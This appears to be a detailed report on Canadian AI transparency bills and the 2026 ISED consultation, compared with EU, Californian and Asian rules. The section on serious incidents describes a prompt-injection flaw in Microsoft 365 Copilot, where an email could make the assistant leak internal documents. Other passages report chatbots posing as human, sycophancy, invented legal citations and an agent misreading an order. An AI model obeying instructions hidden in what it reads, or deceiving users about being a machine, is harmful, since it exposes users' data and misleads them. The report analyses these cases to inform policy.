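Section 53 of Bill C-34 would probably not stop Mike from claiming to be human. Mike could meet the bill's definition of a chatbot service, although the dealership might argue that a bot built to sell cars cannot simulate a sustained relationship. But a local dealership is unlikely to have enough users to reach the threshold, and Cabinet could designate its chatbot only if it found a significant risk of harm. The model's developer would not be responsible for Mike's behaviour under the bill unless it also operated the dealership's service. If the developer's own public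 chatbot had millions of users, the developer would have to take measures to stop that chatbot from claiming to be human.

Bill C-36 applies to businesses of any size, so it would cover the dealership's handling of the customer's information. If the dealership relied on her consent, it would have to tell her in plain language what it was collecting, why, and what the foreseeable consequences were. Section 16 invalidates consent obtained through deceptive or misleading practices. She could argue that she revealed her income only because she thought she was speaking to a person. The dealership might reply that it needed the income to provide a service she had requested, in which case it would not need her consent. That reply would be weaker if the dealership also used her income to decide how hard to push her toward an expensive model.

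She could also ask why the system had recommended against financing, if the refusal was significant enough, and ask the dealership to dispose of the conversation. But Bill C-36 does not expressly require the dealership to tell her at the start that Mike is software. If the dealership posted a realistic AI-generated video of a satisfied buyer on a large social media platform, the platform might have to label it under Bill C-34, but the video would need no label on the dealership's own website.

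### The proposed Commission

Both bills rely on a regulator that does not yet exist. Bill C-34 would establish it as the Digital Safety Commission of Canada, and Bill C-36 would rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)*. Cabinet would appoint three to five full-time members for renewable terms of up to five years and could remove them only for cause. This would make the Commission more independent than AIDA's commissioner would have been.

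For online safety, the regulator could summon witnesses, demand documents, send inspectors and order a company to change what it does. Companies could face penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and each day a violation continued would count separately. A company could avoid liability by showing due diligence. Defying an order or misleading the regulator would be an offence, with a maximum fine of $20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

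A Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner within the same body would investigate privacy complaints. Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) puts the maximum penalties at $10 million or 3% of global revenue, and the maximum fines for offences at $25 million or 5%. Bill C-36 would also create a right to sue for damages. According to The Canadian Press, the current Privacy Commissioner cannot issue binding orders or fines, and his office had been requesting these powers for years. The bill would give them to the new regulator instead.

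### From royal assent to the first penalty

Government officials expected to take 18 months to set up the regulator, and Martin-Bariteau gave a similar estimate, counting from the passage of Bill C-34. The Canadian Press concluded in June 2026 that the surveillance pricing rules were unlikely before 2028, even if Parliament acted quickly. Bill C-34 was still in committee in early December, so even if it received royal assent in January 2027, the regulator would start in July 2028 on that timeline.

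The timeline below assumes that both bills receive royal assent in June 2027. It allows about a year for the regulator to draft, publish and finish its first regulations, and another year for a privacy complaint to go through investigation and review.

| Step | Likely date |
| --- | --- |
| Royal assent | June 2027 |
| The proposed Commission is in place | December 2028 |
| First orders under duties that do not need its regulations | First half of 2029 |
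| Final criteria for labelling synthetic content | Late 2029 |
| First binding decision on an automated-decision complaint | Early 2030 |

Some steps could happen sooner. Cabinet could set the user thresholds itself, and Bill C-34 lets the chairperson exercise all the regulator's online safety powers alone until at least two other members take office. If the chairperson is appointed early, they could issue an order against a large chatbot company in 2028. The labelling rules would take longer, because platforms would need the regulator's criteria to know what to label. Cabinet would also choose when the provisions take effect and might give companies extra time to prepare.

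Geist's prediction that Bill C-36 is unlikely to improve transparency in automated decision-making before 2030 fits this timeline fairly well. The government seems likely to wait for the regulator before bringing the privacy law into force, because the same law repeals the PIPEDA rules that the Privacy Commissioner now enforces. If that means an 18-month delay after royal assent, any assent after June 2028 would push the law's start to 2030 or later and prove him right.

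If the bills receive royal assent in 2027, companies could have a legal duty to explain decisions by late 2028 or 2029, and some would presumably comply without waiting for an order. Geist may therefore be too pessimistic about how soon the first explanations could arrive. But the regulator would probably not have ruled by then on which effects are significant enough to require an explanation, or on how detailed one must be. A reasonable estimate for explanations that people could rely on and enforce is 2030, though that would be optimistic if the bills take much longer to pass.

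### The narrower laws

Parliament acted more quickly on two specific abuses of AI. Bill C-16, the Protecting Victims Act, makes it a crime to share sexualized deepfakes without consent, and Bill C-25, the Strong and Free Elections Act, targets deepfakes in elections. ISED calls these laws "targeted measures", and neither creates a general duty to label synthetic content. Bill C-8, as introduced in June 2025, would require designated operators of critical systems, in sectors such as banking, energy and telecommunications, to report cyber security incidents to the government. Operators could have to report an attack carried out with AI, but not a lending model that discriminated against applicants.

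### Reactions to the bills

Two AI safety advocates called Bill C-34 a good first step in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, said its effectiveness would depend heavily on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted the government to go further against sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. The bill addresses this only in part. Its rule on manipulation covers emotional attachment that may isolate users or detach them from reality, so a chatbot that praised a bad business plan would not break it. Kristie Carrier, who is suing OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, said the bill was long overdue.

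Bill C-36 would move oversight of businesses from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the new regulator. Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne still welcomed the bill as "a pivotal step for privacy in Canada" in his office's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026). AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* (2026) reports that Geist drew attention to the transfer, and that the Canadian Civil Liberties Association criticized the bill's broad exceptions and thought it did too little about documented harms from AI.

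*Canada's Bill C-34*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes most of the online safety regime as unknown because it depends on future regulations. Solomon told Osman that the new laws and their regulator were a "very comprehensive way to gain trust" without placing an undue burden on companies. Martin-Bariteau said "we have a good foundation" but was less sure that the government could carry out the plan.

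## July 2026: what the discussion paper asked

Bills C-34 and C-36 would set no new disclosure rules for much of the AI that Canadians encounter. On 23 July, ISED asked the public what, if anything, the government should do about the AI those rules would not cover. Its discussion paper has 24 sets of questions, four on each of the five areas and four that apply to all of them. In every area, ISED asked who should provide the information and whether current business practices and laws are good enough. Respondents who thought current practices and laws fell short could suggest any of the tools in the paper, from literacy programmes to regulation.

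Solomon promoted the consultation with an AI-generated video of Toronto's CN Tower taking off like a rocket (Karadeglija, 2026, *Human or AI bot?*). The video would need a label if the aim of labelling is to tell people whenever AI helped make something. It probably wouldn't if the aim is to help them spot content that misrepresents reality, since few people would mistake it for news footage. ISED described both aims without choosing between them.

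### AI-generated content

People now come across AI-generated news reports, product reviews and music, often with no sign that AI was involved. Tracks that imitate prominent musicians reach millions of listeners on streaming services. Realistic fakes have also appeared during wildfire emergencies, when a false picture of an open road could put lives at risk.

Any labelling rule has to define what counts as AI-generated, and ISED gave several borderline cases: a photograph that a smartphone processes with AI before saving, an article that AI drafted and a journalist mostly rewrote, and a song in which a musician sings over an AI backing track. A rule covering all of these would put labels on many ordinary photographs, but a rule limited to content that AI made from scratch would miss a real photograph to which someone had added a weapon.

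The case study is about fraud. In 2023 an Ottawa couple lost a significant sum after following investment advice in a deepfake video of a well-known person. In a KPMG survey of large Canadian businesses, nearly three-quarters reported losing 1% to 5% of their annual profits to AI-powered fraud in the previous year. Deepfake documents and phone calls that imitated executives were among the most common attacks.

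These losses are a good reason to act against deepfakes but a weaker argument for labels, because fraudsters will not label their own deepfakes and a phone call has nowhere to show a label. ISED also accepted that determined bad actors can remove or evade the marks that software adds.

### How watermarks and metadata work

Many developers of generative AI already mark their output in two ways that people cannot see. One is a hidden watermark, which is part of the content itself. When the system generates a picture, it alters some of the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. The alterations form a pattern that matching software can detect. Google's SynthID can mark images, audio, text and video this way. Software made for one company's watermark may not detect another's.

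The other method, provenance metadata, leaves the picture alone and adds a record to the file:

1. The software that creates the picture records where it came from and whether AI was involved.
2. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the system, the program adds the changes to the record.
3. A platform that receives the file can read the record and show its users a label.

A group of large technology companies, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), has written a specification for attaching such records securely. A screenshot loses the record because it creates a new file, but a watermark can survive because its pattern is in the pixels. Using both therefore makes sense, though they don't help with a picture from a generator that applies neither.

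Text is harder to mark than images because a short email has perhaps a hundred words, compared with millions of pixels in a picture, and changing one word may change the meaning. A text watermark usually works by making the model slightly more likely to choose certain words, which leaves a statistical pattern in a long enough passage. Rewording the passage, by hand or with another model, can destroy the pattern. ISED reported that text watermarks are still brittle and easy to remove, and that many experts consider them too immature for reliable use. The techniques for images, audio and video are comparatively well developed.

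Even accurate labels can mislead, because users of a platform that labels most AI-generated images may assume that unlabelled images are real. If nine out of ten fake wildfire photographs carry a label, the tenth, whose maker removed the label, may fool more people than it would on a platform with no labels. ISED also raised the opposite risk, that people who see labels everywhere will stop paying attention to them.

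Meta labels content when its systems detect signs of AI, and at first it flagged photographs with only minor edits, such as those made with retouching tools. Critics found the label too broad to mean much, and Meta adjusted its policy and added material to help users interpret what they see. Meta and YouTube also ask users to declare AI-generated content, which depends on users' honesty.

Provenance records could also create a privacy problem. A record of where a video came from might reveal who filmed or published it, which could endanger someone who exposes wrongdoing. This is one reason to limit what a record has to contain. Nearly everyone who sees an AI-generated picture would find it useful to know that AI generated it, but they often have no use for the name of the person who made it.

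Canadian law has no general duty to label AI-generated content, and the one in Bill C-34 covers only platforms. ISED asked which kinds of content matter most, and whether watermarks, metadata or visible disclaimers would serve people best. California, the European Union, South Korea and China already have labelling rules, but there is little evidence so far on whether these rules help people identify AI-generated content.

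### Knowing when one is dealing with AI

The case study for this area involved a chatbot named Quinn. In May 2026 a Toronto man asked a dealership about selling back his car, which was there for major repairs. Quinn, which never indicated that it was not a person, offered him $27,162.79 by text message. It told him that the dealership would consider his counteroffer of $28,500, and it set up a time to complete the sale. A sales consultant then phoned to withdraw the offer, explaining that Quinn was an AI chatbot that had made a mistake and that the dealership would pay at most $20,000.

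The offer for the car, a 2021 BMW X3, was exactly what the customer still owed on it. The dealership said the chatbot had confused the loan payout with the purchase price, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* reported that the customer said he felt embarrassed. The dealership honoured the original offer after CBC News contacted it.

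If Quinn had identified itself as AI, the customer might have asked an employee to confirm the price before counting on the money. But he still would not have known whether the dealership had authorized Quinn to buy cars. A more useful notice would have told him that an employee had to approve every offer. ISED similarly suggested that meaningful disclosure might have to cover a system's role, its use of personal information and the human oversight behind it. Bill C-34 would probably not require any of this from a local dealership, and a chatbot that works by text message might not meet the bill's definition.

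Most companies give customers some indication that they are dealing with AI, but the wording varies. Some call a system AI-powered, while others call it a "virtual assistant" or refer to "built-in intelligence". A company may want to advertise AI when it makes a product look advanced and keep quiet about it where customers expect privacy, so voluntary disclosure may be weakest where customers would most want it.

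Requiring a notice for every use of AI would have its own drawbacks. People who see the same warning all day learn to ignore it, which ISED called "banner blindness" or "disclosure fatigue". Businesses also use AI for many background tasks that hardly affect anyone. If a shop had to announce that AI sorts its invoices, customers would learn nothing useful and might pay less attention to the notice on its chatbot.

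There are several ways to decide which uses need a notice. A rule aimed at deception would cover systems that people could mistake for a human, including Quinn, but not software that ranks job applicants without talking to them. A rule based on the stakes would cover that software, and probably the sale of a $27,000 car, but not a chatbot that reschedules a haircut. Some people would prefer separate rules for each sector. It is also debatable whether someone who sees posts chosen by a recommendation algorithm is interacting with AI.

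The deception rule seems easiest to justify for chatbots, since the notice costs businesses almost nothing and few honest ones need customers to believe a machine is a person. The stakes matter more for background systems. ISED asked both when people need to know about AI and when they do not. No federal law currently requires such notices in general, and Ontario's existing rule covers only hiring.

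Developers and deployers can both affect what a user learns. A developer can train a model to answer truthfully when someone asks if it is human, while the deployer gives it a name and writes the opening message. A duty on the deployer would be simpler to enforce, because the regulator would only have to look at what the user saw.

### Information about AI systems

People cannot judge whether to rely on a system just from a disclosure that it uses AI. Two products can use similar models and look alike to the user, yet differ greatly in reliability. A general chatbot may have no training data about events after a certain date, and may answer from patterns in its training data without checking a source. A specialized legal tool might first search a curated collection of court decisions.

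ISED illustrated the danger with the example of fictitious cases cited in legal proceedings. A review of the Canadian legal database CanLII found 132 decisions from 44 courts and tribunals, between January 2024 and March 2026, in which at least one party had cited a fictitious case. In 96 of these decisions, the court or tribunal found or inferred that AI had generated the fictitious cases.

Other counts for nearly the same period differ. The company Courtready searched CanLII by keyword and found 111 decisions up to 10 March 2026, and in 82 of them the court found or presumed that AI was involved. Courtready called this a conservative estimate because its search missed unpublished decisions and those with unusual wording. By 13 April the count was 138 decisions and at least 249 fictitious citations, according to National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis*.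 These figures exclude citations that nobody noticed, so the true number is presumably higher.

In the 2024 case *Zhang v. Chen*, a British Columbia lawyer submitted two citations that ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that generative AI was "still no substitute for the professional expertise" that the justice system requires of lawyers, as quoted in the University of Alberta's *Selected Canadian Legal Decisions and Directives Regarding Generative AI* (2025).

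The example only partly supports the case for better information. AI companies had warned for years that chatbots can invent facts, so the lawyers and litigants in these cases could have known. A longer technical document would probably not have helped them. A warning next to each citation might have, or a link to the decision that wouldn't work if the decision didn't exist.

Courts also influence how careful people are. Macintosh Zheng (2026) reviewed 177 Canadian decisions that flagged a fictitious citation or another misuse of AI, and found that the adjudicator imposed no consequence in 60 of them. One lawyer had to pay $17,550 in costs, and another had to pay $100. *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found that two-thirds of those surveyed had no AI policy.

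Many leading developers already publish model cards and system cards. A model card describes what a model can do, where it fails and what it is suitable for. A system card describes how a finished product behaves and what safeguards surround the model. Some developers also publish safety frameworks that explain how they identify and manage risks.

Businesses still struggle to compare products because developers choose what to include in their documents, outsiders verify little of it, and the documents are becoming longer and more technical. A standard template would make comparison easier, but ISED reported concerns that a rigid one would not suit such different systems. A template could probably meet most of this objection if it had a short common core covering intended uses, known failures and test results, and left developers free to add the rest.

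Developers disclose much less about training data. Some describe the types of data they used, but detailed disclosure is rare and no widely adopted standard exists for recording where the data came from. People want this information for different reasons:

- An individual may want to know whether a company trained a model on her personal information.
- An auditor may need to check the data for bias.
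- A company that builds on the model may need to know whether the data fits its own customers.
- An author may want to seek a licence fee or enforce her copyright.

A general description could be enough for the company, but the author needs a list of individual works. Such a list could run to millions of items and show competitors how a developer built its model. ISED asked how to balance transparency against protecting confidential business information, and specifically mentioned "input transparency", meaning information about training data. The closest existing federal measure is the Code, which is voluntary.

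### Serious incidents

In January 2025, security researchers found a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that many Canadian organizations use. An attacker could have sent an email that made Copilot open internal documents and pass them to the attacker, without the recipient clicking on anything. This is a prompt injection attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. The researchers told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw before the details became public in June.

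The delay protected Copilot's users, because early publication would have shown attackers how to exploit the problem. It also kept the public unaware of the problem for about five months. A confidential report could have informed a regulator without alerting attackers, provided the regulator could keep it secret. ISED used the case to ask when companies should disclose such problems, to whom and in how much detail.

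A reporting rule would first have to define a serious incident. ISED's annex to the 2023 amendments gave death and bodily harm as examples of serious harm. If a regulator read the term narrowly, even a large leak of documents might not count. By contrast, the OECD's public incident monitor includes much less severe harm. Its entry on Quinn, *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), describes financial and emotional harm to the customer. That entry makes sense in a research database, but a legal duty that broad could leave a regulator with too many reports about problems like mispriced cars.

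The OECD monitor uses language models to find and classify news stories. In the AI Incident Database, people submit incidents and editors approve them. ISED expected this approach to produce better information about fewer events. Both rely on incidents that have already become public. If the BMW customer had quietly accepted $20,000, the monitor would probably have missed the case.

Companies see more, but they have good reasons to stay silent because a report can become evidence in a lawsuit, prompt an investigation or damage a firm's reputation. ISED pointed to aviation, which has a long-standing system of voluntary and confidential reporting. The system shields participants from most liability, and the data they share helps the industry prevent accidents.

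Aviation is a useful model, but its voluntary, confidential reporting system is only part of it. Canada also requires reports of aircraft accidents, so airlines cannot keep the worst events to themselves. An AI scheme that copied only the confidential part would give the public little information and could make it harder for injured people to get compensation. Combining mandatory reports of serious harm with protected reports of near misses would work better. ISED left that option open and suggested sharing the lessons with other companies.

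It also matters who has to report problems. Suppose ten clinics use the same AI tool to write up medical appointments, and each notices a few wrong drug names. The clinics are likely to spot the errors first, but only the developer may be able to see that one software update caused them all. If only the clinics had to report, they would file ten small reports that didn't explain the cause, while a developer reporting alone would rely on the clinics to complain. Each clinic could instead report to the developer, which would then have to report the pattern.

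Canadian rules already require reports about consumer products, medical devices, aircraft, ships, pipelines and trains. The regulators for these sectors could also ask about AI. But a hiring system that discriminates or a chatbot that gives dangerous advice may not fit these categories. ISED asked where such gaps are and who should collect the reports, giving regulators and non-profit organizations as examples.

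None of its questions dealt with when AI companies should refer users to the police, which had become an issue after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

### AI agents

The last of the five case studies is hypothetical. A consumer gives an AI agent access to her credit card and shopping account and tells it to reorder a household item every month without asking her each time. The agent misreads the instruction and orders twelve packages instead of one package of twelve. It is unclear whether she, the business operating the agent or its developer should bear the cost.

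The agent in this example had permission to buy, but it made a mistake in using that permission. ISED warned that users may not know what they have allowed an agent to do, when it is acting for them, whether a person is still in control, or how to undo an action. A clear permission screen could let the consumer set a monthly spending cap, which would limit the damage if the agent still misunderstood her.

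An activity log could help settle who was at fault. It might record the consumer's instruction, the product page the agent opened, the quantity it selected and when it paid. If the instruction was clear and the page was accurate, she would have a strong complaint against the company operating the agent. If the page confused single items with packages, the shop might share the blame. The log would also contain a detailed history of her purchases, so a rule requiring logs would need to limit who could read them and for how long.

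An agent could present a digital credential that identifies it, which the shop's website could verify before accepting an order. The shop might then ask the customer to confirm anything unusual. The credentials would also help when several agents handle one order. If the consumer's agent deals with the retailer's agent, which then instructs a delivery company's agent, somebody has to be able to trace which agent changed the quantity ordered. ISED called this the "chain of custody".

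Businesses can already buy software that records what their agents do and restricts which tools the agents can use. The OpenTelemetry project is developing a common format for these records, and Anthropic lets organizations use OpenTelemetry to monitor its Claude Cowork agent. Some independent services test agents against published security standards before a company deploys them. These products mostly serve organizations, but a person whose agent buys her groceries may have nothing similar.

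ISED described industry work on logs and credentials as "not yet mature" and left open whether government action would add anything. It also called the market for agents nascent, although many people can already give an agent their credit card, even if the technical standards may be immature. ISED's own examples fit poorly with that description. They include agents in ChatGPT and Gemini, shopping through Amazon's Alexa, and customer service agents that issue refunds.

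Canada has no rules specifically for AI agents. Consumer protection law requires products to be reasonably safe and to work as advertised, and people can sue a company whose carelessness caused foreseeable harm. Canadian court decisions about other AI malfunctions suggest that deployers can be liable, but some businesses say users are responsible when an agent does not follow their directions. Few consumers would sue over eleven unwanted packages of paper towels, so the right to sue is not much help without a simple way to get a refund.

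ISED asked who should disclose the use of agents, what they should record and who should receive the information. It could reasonably wait for better technical standards before requiring a particular kind of log or credential, but telling users what an agent can do with their money does not depend on those standards.

### What returned from AIDA, and what did not

Four of the five areas have a close equivalent in AIDA or its 2023 amendments. ISED also asked about several possibilities the bill had not covered.

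| Area | Closest duty in AIDA or its amendments | What is new in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-generated content | Suppliers of general-purpose systems make best efforts to ensure that people can identify AI output | Labels on platforms, and how much AI editing should count |
| AI interaction | Any system that people could mistake for a human identifies itself as AI | Notices to people whom AI affects without talking to them |
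| Information about systems | Public descriptions, and model cards for business customers | Public information about training data |
| Serious incidents | Operators report serious harm to the commissioner | Protection from liability, and sharing lessons with other companies |
| AI agents | No specific duty | Activity logs, identity credentials and disclosure of what agents may do |

The discussion paper returns to ideas from the amendments but is less definite about them. The amendments assigned each duty to a particular company in the supply chain, whereas in 2026 ISED asked respondents who should be responsible. The department may have learned from the reaction to AIDA, which it had drafted without public consultation. It also had more reason to be cautious about watermarks, because by 2026 text watermarking clearly lagged behind watermarking for images, audio and video. The amendments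 had treated all four alike.

AIDA did not mention agents but might have applied to some of them. An agent that can shop, send email and book meetings would probably have counted as a general-purpose system under the amendments, so its supplier would have had the same duties as the maker of a chatbot like ChatGPT. The amendments had no specific duty to record an agent's actions or let websites identify it.

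The consultation left out most of AIDA's duties to make systems safer, such as risk assessment and testing before release. It also left out the written accountability framework that the amendments would have required. That framework, which Austin and colleagues set out in full, would have covered staff responsibilities, training, and policies on risk and data. During an audit, the commissioner could have entered a company's premises and tested its systems.

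This difference would matter to a job applicant rejected by biased software. AIDA would have put the first responsibility on companies, requiring the vendor to take measures against the bias. A pure transparency rule might require the vendor to publish the software's error rates but let it keep selling the product. An employer might then choose better software, and the applicant could use the figures in a human rights complaint, but she would have to find out about the bias and act on it herself.

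These safety duties were outside the scope of a consultation about transparency, but ISED did not reject them. Bill C-34 would give social media and chatbot companies some duties to reduce risk. But for most other AI, including hiring software, neither the consultation nor the June bills would replace AIDA's general requirement to assess and reduce risks.

### Small firms, provinces and whether to act at all

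The final four sets of questions apply to all five areas. One is about how any measures should treat small and medium-sized businesses. The amendments to AIDA would have let companies adapt their accountability frameworks to their size and the risks of their systems. Ontario exempts employers with fewer than 25 employees from its hiring rule. For transparency, the cost of each duty may be a better guide than the size of the firm, since even a small dealership can easily add a sentence identifying its chatbot.

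ISED also asked how federal measures could fit with provincial and foreign rules. In addition to its rule on hiring, Ontario has a law that requires AI accountability frameworks in its public sector. If federal definitions differed from Ontario's, a company might have to describe the same system in two ways. Provinces regulate most employment, so a federal rule might not cover some of the hiring software that ISED used as an example. Accepting one notice under both sets of rules would reduce duplication.

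Another question is how to keep the rules up to date as the technology changes. Under the 2023 amendments, a general-purpose system would have counted as new if a change made its public description inaccurate or could stop the required marking measures from working. Its supplier would then have had to meet the requirements again, including a third-party assessment. That would have kept descriptions current, but it could have been expensive for a company that updates its model every few weeks. Requiring suppliers to correct the description promptly would be cheaper and would achieve much of the same purpose.

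The remaining question is where transparency matters most and where action would be premature. Agents are an obvious area in which to wait, given what ISED wrote about immature standards, and text watermarks are another. There is much less reason to delay telling customers that a chatbot is not human, because that needs no new technology.

ISED did not commit the government to legislation in any of the five areas. It wrote that the consultation would inform "whether further action is needed". Champagne had been far more insistent in November 2023, when he wrote to the Commons committee that it was "pivotal that we pass AIDA now". In the letter, published with ISED's annex, he warned that AI systems used across many industries would otherwise remain unregulated for many more years.

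## August 2026: foreign transparency laws Canada could follow

ISED asked respondents which foreign approaches could best inform Canada's own. The European Union's transparency rules for AI took effect on 2 August 2026, ten days after ISED opened the consultation. They are in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Article 50 covers two of ISED's five areas, AI-generated content and interactions with AI. Other parts of the Act cover information about AI models and serious incidents.

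### Europe's notices, marks and labels

Article 50 splits its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has another company develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system for professional purposes. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers outside the EU must also comply if they sell there or if people there use their systems' output. So a Toronto company whose chatbot serves customers in Paris is already subject to these rules.

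Providers must design chatbots, agents and avatars so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI. The duty applies when the system itself holds a two-way exchange with a person. A provider can skip the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious, but the Commission wants companies to read that exception narrowly. If Quinn, the BMW dealership's chatbot, had been texting customers in Munich under these rules, it would almost certainly have had to identify itself in its first message. Unlike the duty in Bill C-34, the European duty does not depend on how many users a chatbot has or whether it can simulate a relationship.

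The notice rule does not cover software that works in the background, such as a program that ranks job applicants without talking to them. But deployers must tell people when they use AI to recognize their emotions or sort them by biometric traits, though they do not have to say why.

Providers must put a machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text their AI systems generate, so that software can detect it. The mark must be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible", given the costs and the state of the art, according to the text quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). This resembles the "best efforts" standard in the 2023 amendments to AIDA, and it probably matters most for text. Providers need not mark source code, very short character strings, or the output of tools that only help with standard editing.

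Deployers must label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The subject can be invented if it could plausibly exist. People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. If a work is obviously satirical or artistic, the deployer only has to disclose the deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work.

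Under the European rules, someone who posts a deepfake in a purely personal capacity is not a deployer and does not have to label it, but someone who regularly earns money from posting deepfakes does. Canada's Bill C-34 would cover some personal posts because its duty falls on platforms. Unlike the European rules, it places no duty on the companies that make the generators.

The EU uses hidden marks to show whenever AI was involved and visible labels to help people spot misleading content. ISED had not chosen between these two aims. Under the EU's rules, the company whose software made Solomon's video of the CN Tower taking off would have to mark the file, but the minister's office probably would not have to label the video.

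Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics or public health. They are exempt if a knowledgeable person has reviewed the substance, not just the spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility for the text. The article in ISED's example, which AI drafted and a journalist mostly rewrote, would therefore normally need no label.

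### Delays and enforcement in Europe

On 24 July, the day after ISED opened its consultation, the EU published a law amending the AI Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The text from the Council of the EU (2026) gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August. That grace period has now ended. Nobody has to go back and label content generated before August.

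The same law set later dates for the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as education, biometrics and migration will apply from December 2027, and rules for AI in physical products from August 2028. ISED's discussion paper describes a European duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but that duty will presumably have little effect until the rules that define such systems apply.

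Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), they must provide documentation to authorities and to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Samir Chhabra had questioned the usefulness of these summaries before senators in May. Makers of models that could cause large-scale harm must also report serious incidents to the AI Office.

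National authorities do most of the enforcement of Article 50. The AI Office handles systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, as well as AI built into very large platforms and search engines. It can order a company to explain a system or give access to it. Fines for breaking Article 50 go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A company with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €60,000. By 28 August the AI Office had not pursued any company, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). The Commission acknowledged that enforcement also depends on member states giving their own authorities enough resources.

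On 20 July, the Commission issued guidelines explaining the duties, as noted in Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). It has also approved a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, which more than 180 organizations had signed by early August. ISED notes that the drafters removed or simplified some requirements after complaints about the burden on companies. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the law, while other companies have to prove it in their own way and may receive more requests for information. Canada's 2023 Code offers no such advantage because there is no law behind it, which may help explain why so few of the largest AI companies signed.

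### California's rules for the most advanced models

California's main disclosure rules for AI systems are narrower, applying to "frontier developers", the companies that build the most advanced models. According to ISED's July 2026 description, each must publish a transparency report covering the types of output its models can produce, their intended uses, and any general restrictions on using them.

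Large frontier developers have to publish more:

- a "frontier AI framework", which explains how the company assesses and reduces risks, responds to critical safety incidents, protects its systems from attack and makes sure that its staff follow the framework;
- summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risks, with the results;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so a regulator learns about events that a company might not want to publicize. ISED raised this kind of reporting as one option for Canada.

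These rules would probably not have given Canadian ministers what they wanted after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because they do not require companies to publish their criteria for referring users to the police. They would not help many job applicants either, because a firm that builds hiring software on another company's model is not a frontier developer and would have nothing to publish. AIDA's amendments would have covered both that firm and the model's maker.

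California, much like the EU, requires AI companies to support the identification and detection of AI-generated content. California and New York also require operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are communicating with AI. Colorado and Maine have a broader rule for systems that interact with consumers, and Utah has rules for mental health chatbots and for suppliers that use chatbots to deal with consumers.

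A Canadian law modelled on California's might lose part of its purpose if California's law disappeared. Miller Thomson describes a deregulatory push in the United States and concern there about a state-by-state "patchwork" of AI rules. The EU also dislikes patchworks, but it responded by adopting one law for all its members.

### South Korea, China and Singapore

South Korea's binding rules cover three of ISED's areas. AI companies there must help identify AI-generated content, ensure people know when they are interacting with AI, and disclose information about their systems' capabilities, limitations and safety practices. China requires AI companies to help identify and detect AI-generated or altered content.

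Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary. It describes the risks of AI agents and recommends technical and other measures to organizations that deploy them. Voluntary guidance suits an area where technical standards are still immature. The EU has no law specifically on agents, but Article 50 requires an agent that talks to people to identify itself as AI. A 2024 EU directive on defective products also covers software and can require a company to disclose evidence to someone who sues it, so companies have a reason to keep good logs of what their agents do and why.

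| Area | Binding? | Who must act | Who enforces or receives reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-generated content | Yes, in the EU, California, South Korea and China | EU: providers mark content and deployers label some of it. Elsewhere: AI companies | EU: mainly national authorities |
| AI interaction | Yes, in the EU, South Korea and several US states | EU: providers. California: operators of companion chatbots | EU: mainly national authorities |
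| Information about systems | Yes, in the EU, California and South Korea | EU: makers of general-purpose models. California: frontier developers. South Korea: AI developers | EU: the AI Office |
| Serious incidents | Yes, in the EU and California | EU: makers of the riskiest general-purpose models. California: frontier developers | The AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services |
| AI agents | No specific law in these places. Singapore has voluntary guidance | Organizations that deploy agents | No one |

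### Should Canada copy them?

Global News published *Europe's new AI transparency rules are in effect. Should Canada copy them?* in early August 2026. Experts in Future of Good's *A race to regulate* thought Ottawa could learn from the European model. Michael Geist had earlier proposed an AI Transparency Act that would borrow only part of that model.

The simplest argument for borrowing foreign rules is that the largest AI companies are already working to meet them. Axios reported that Anthropic had announced a watermark for text from future Claude models and planned to offer users a tool to detect it. OpenAI was publishing summaries of its training data and embedding provenance signals in its output, and Google and Meta had promised to adopt and develop marking tools. If Canada accepted the same marks and summaries, these companies would have little extra to do.

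Anthropic's plan also weakens the case for leaving text out of a Canadian rule. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts reject the claim that watermarking makes AI writing worse. But a company's decision to use a text watermark does not make the watermark harder to remove.

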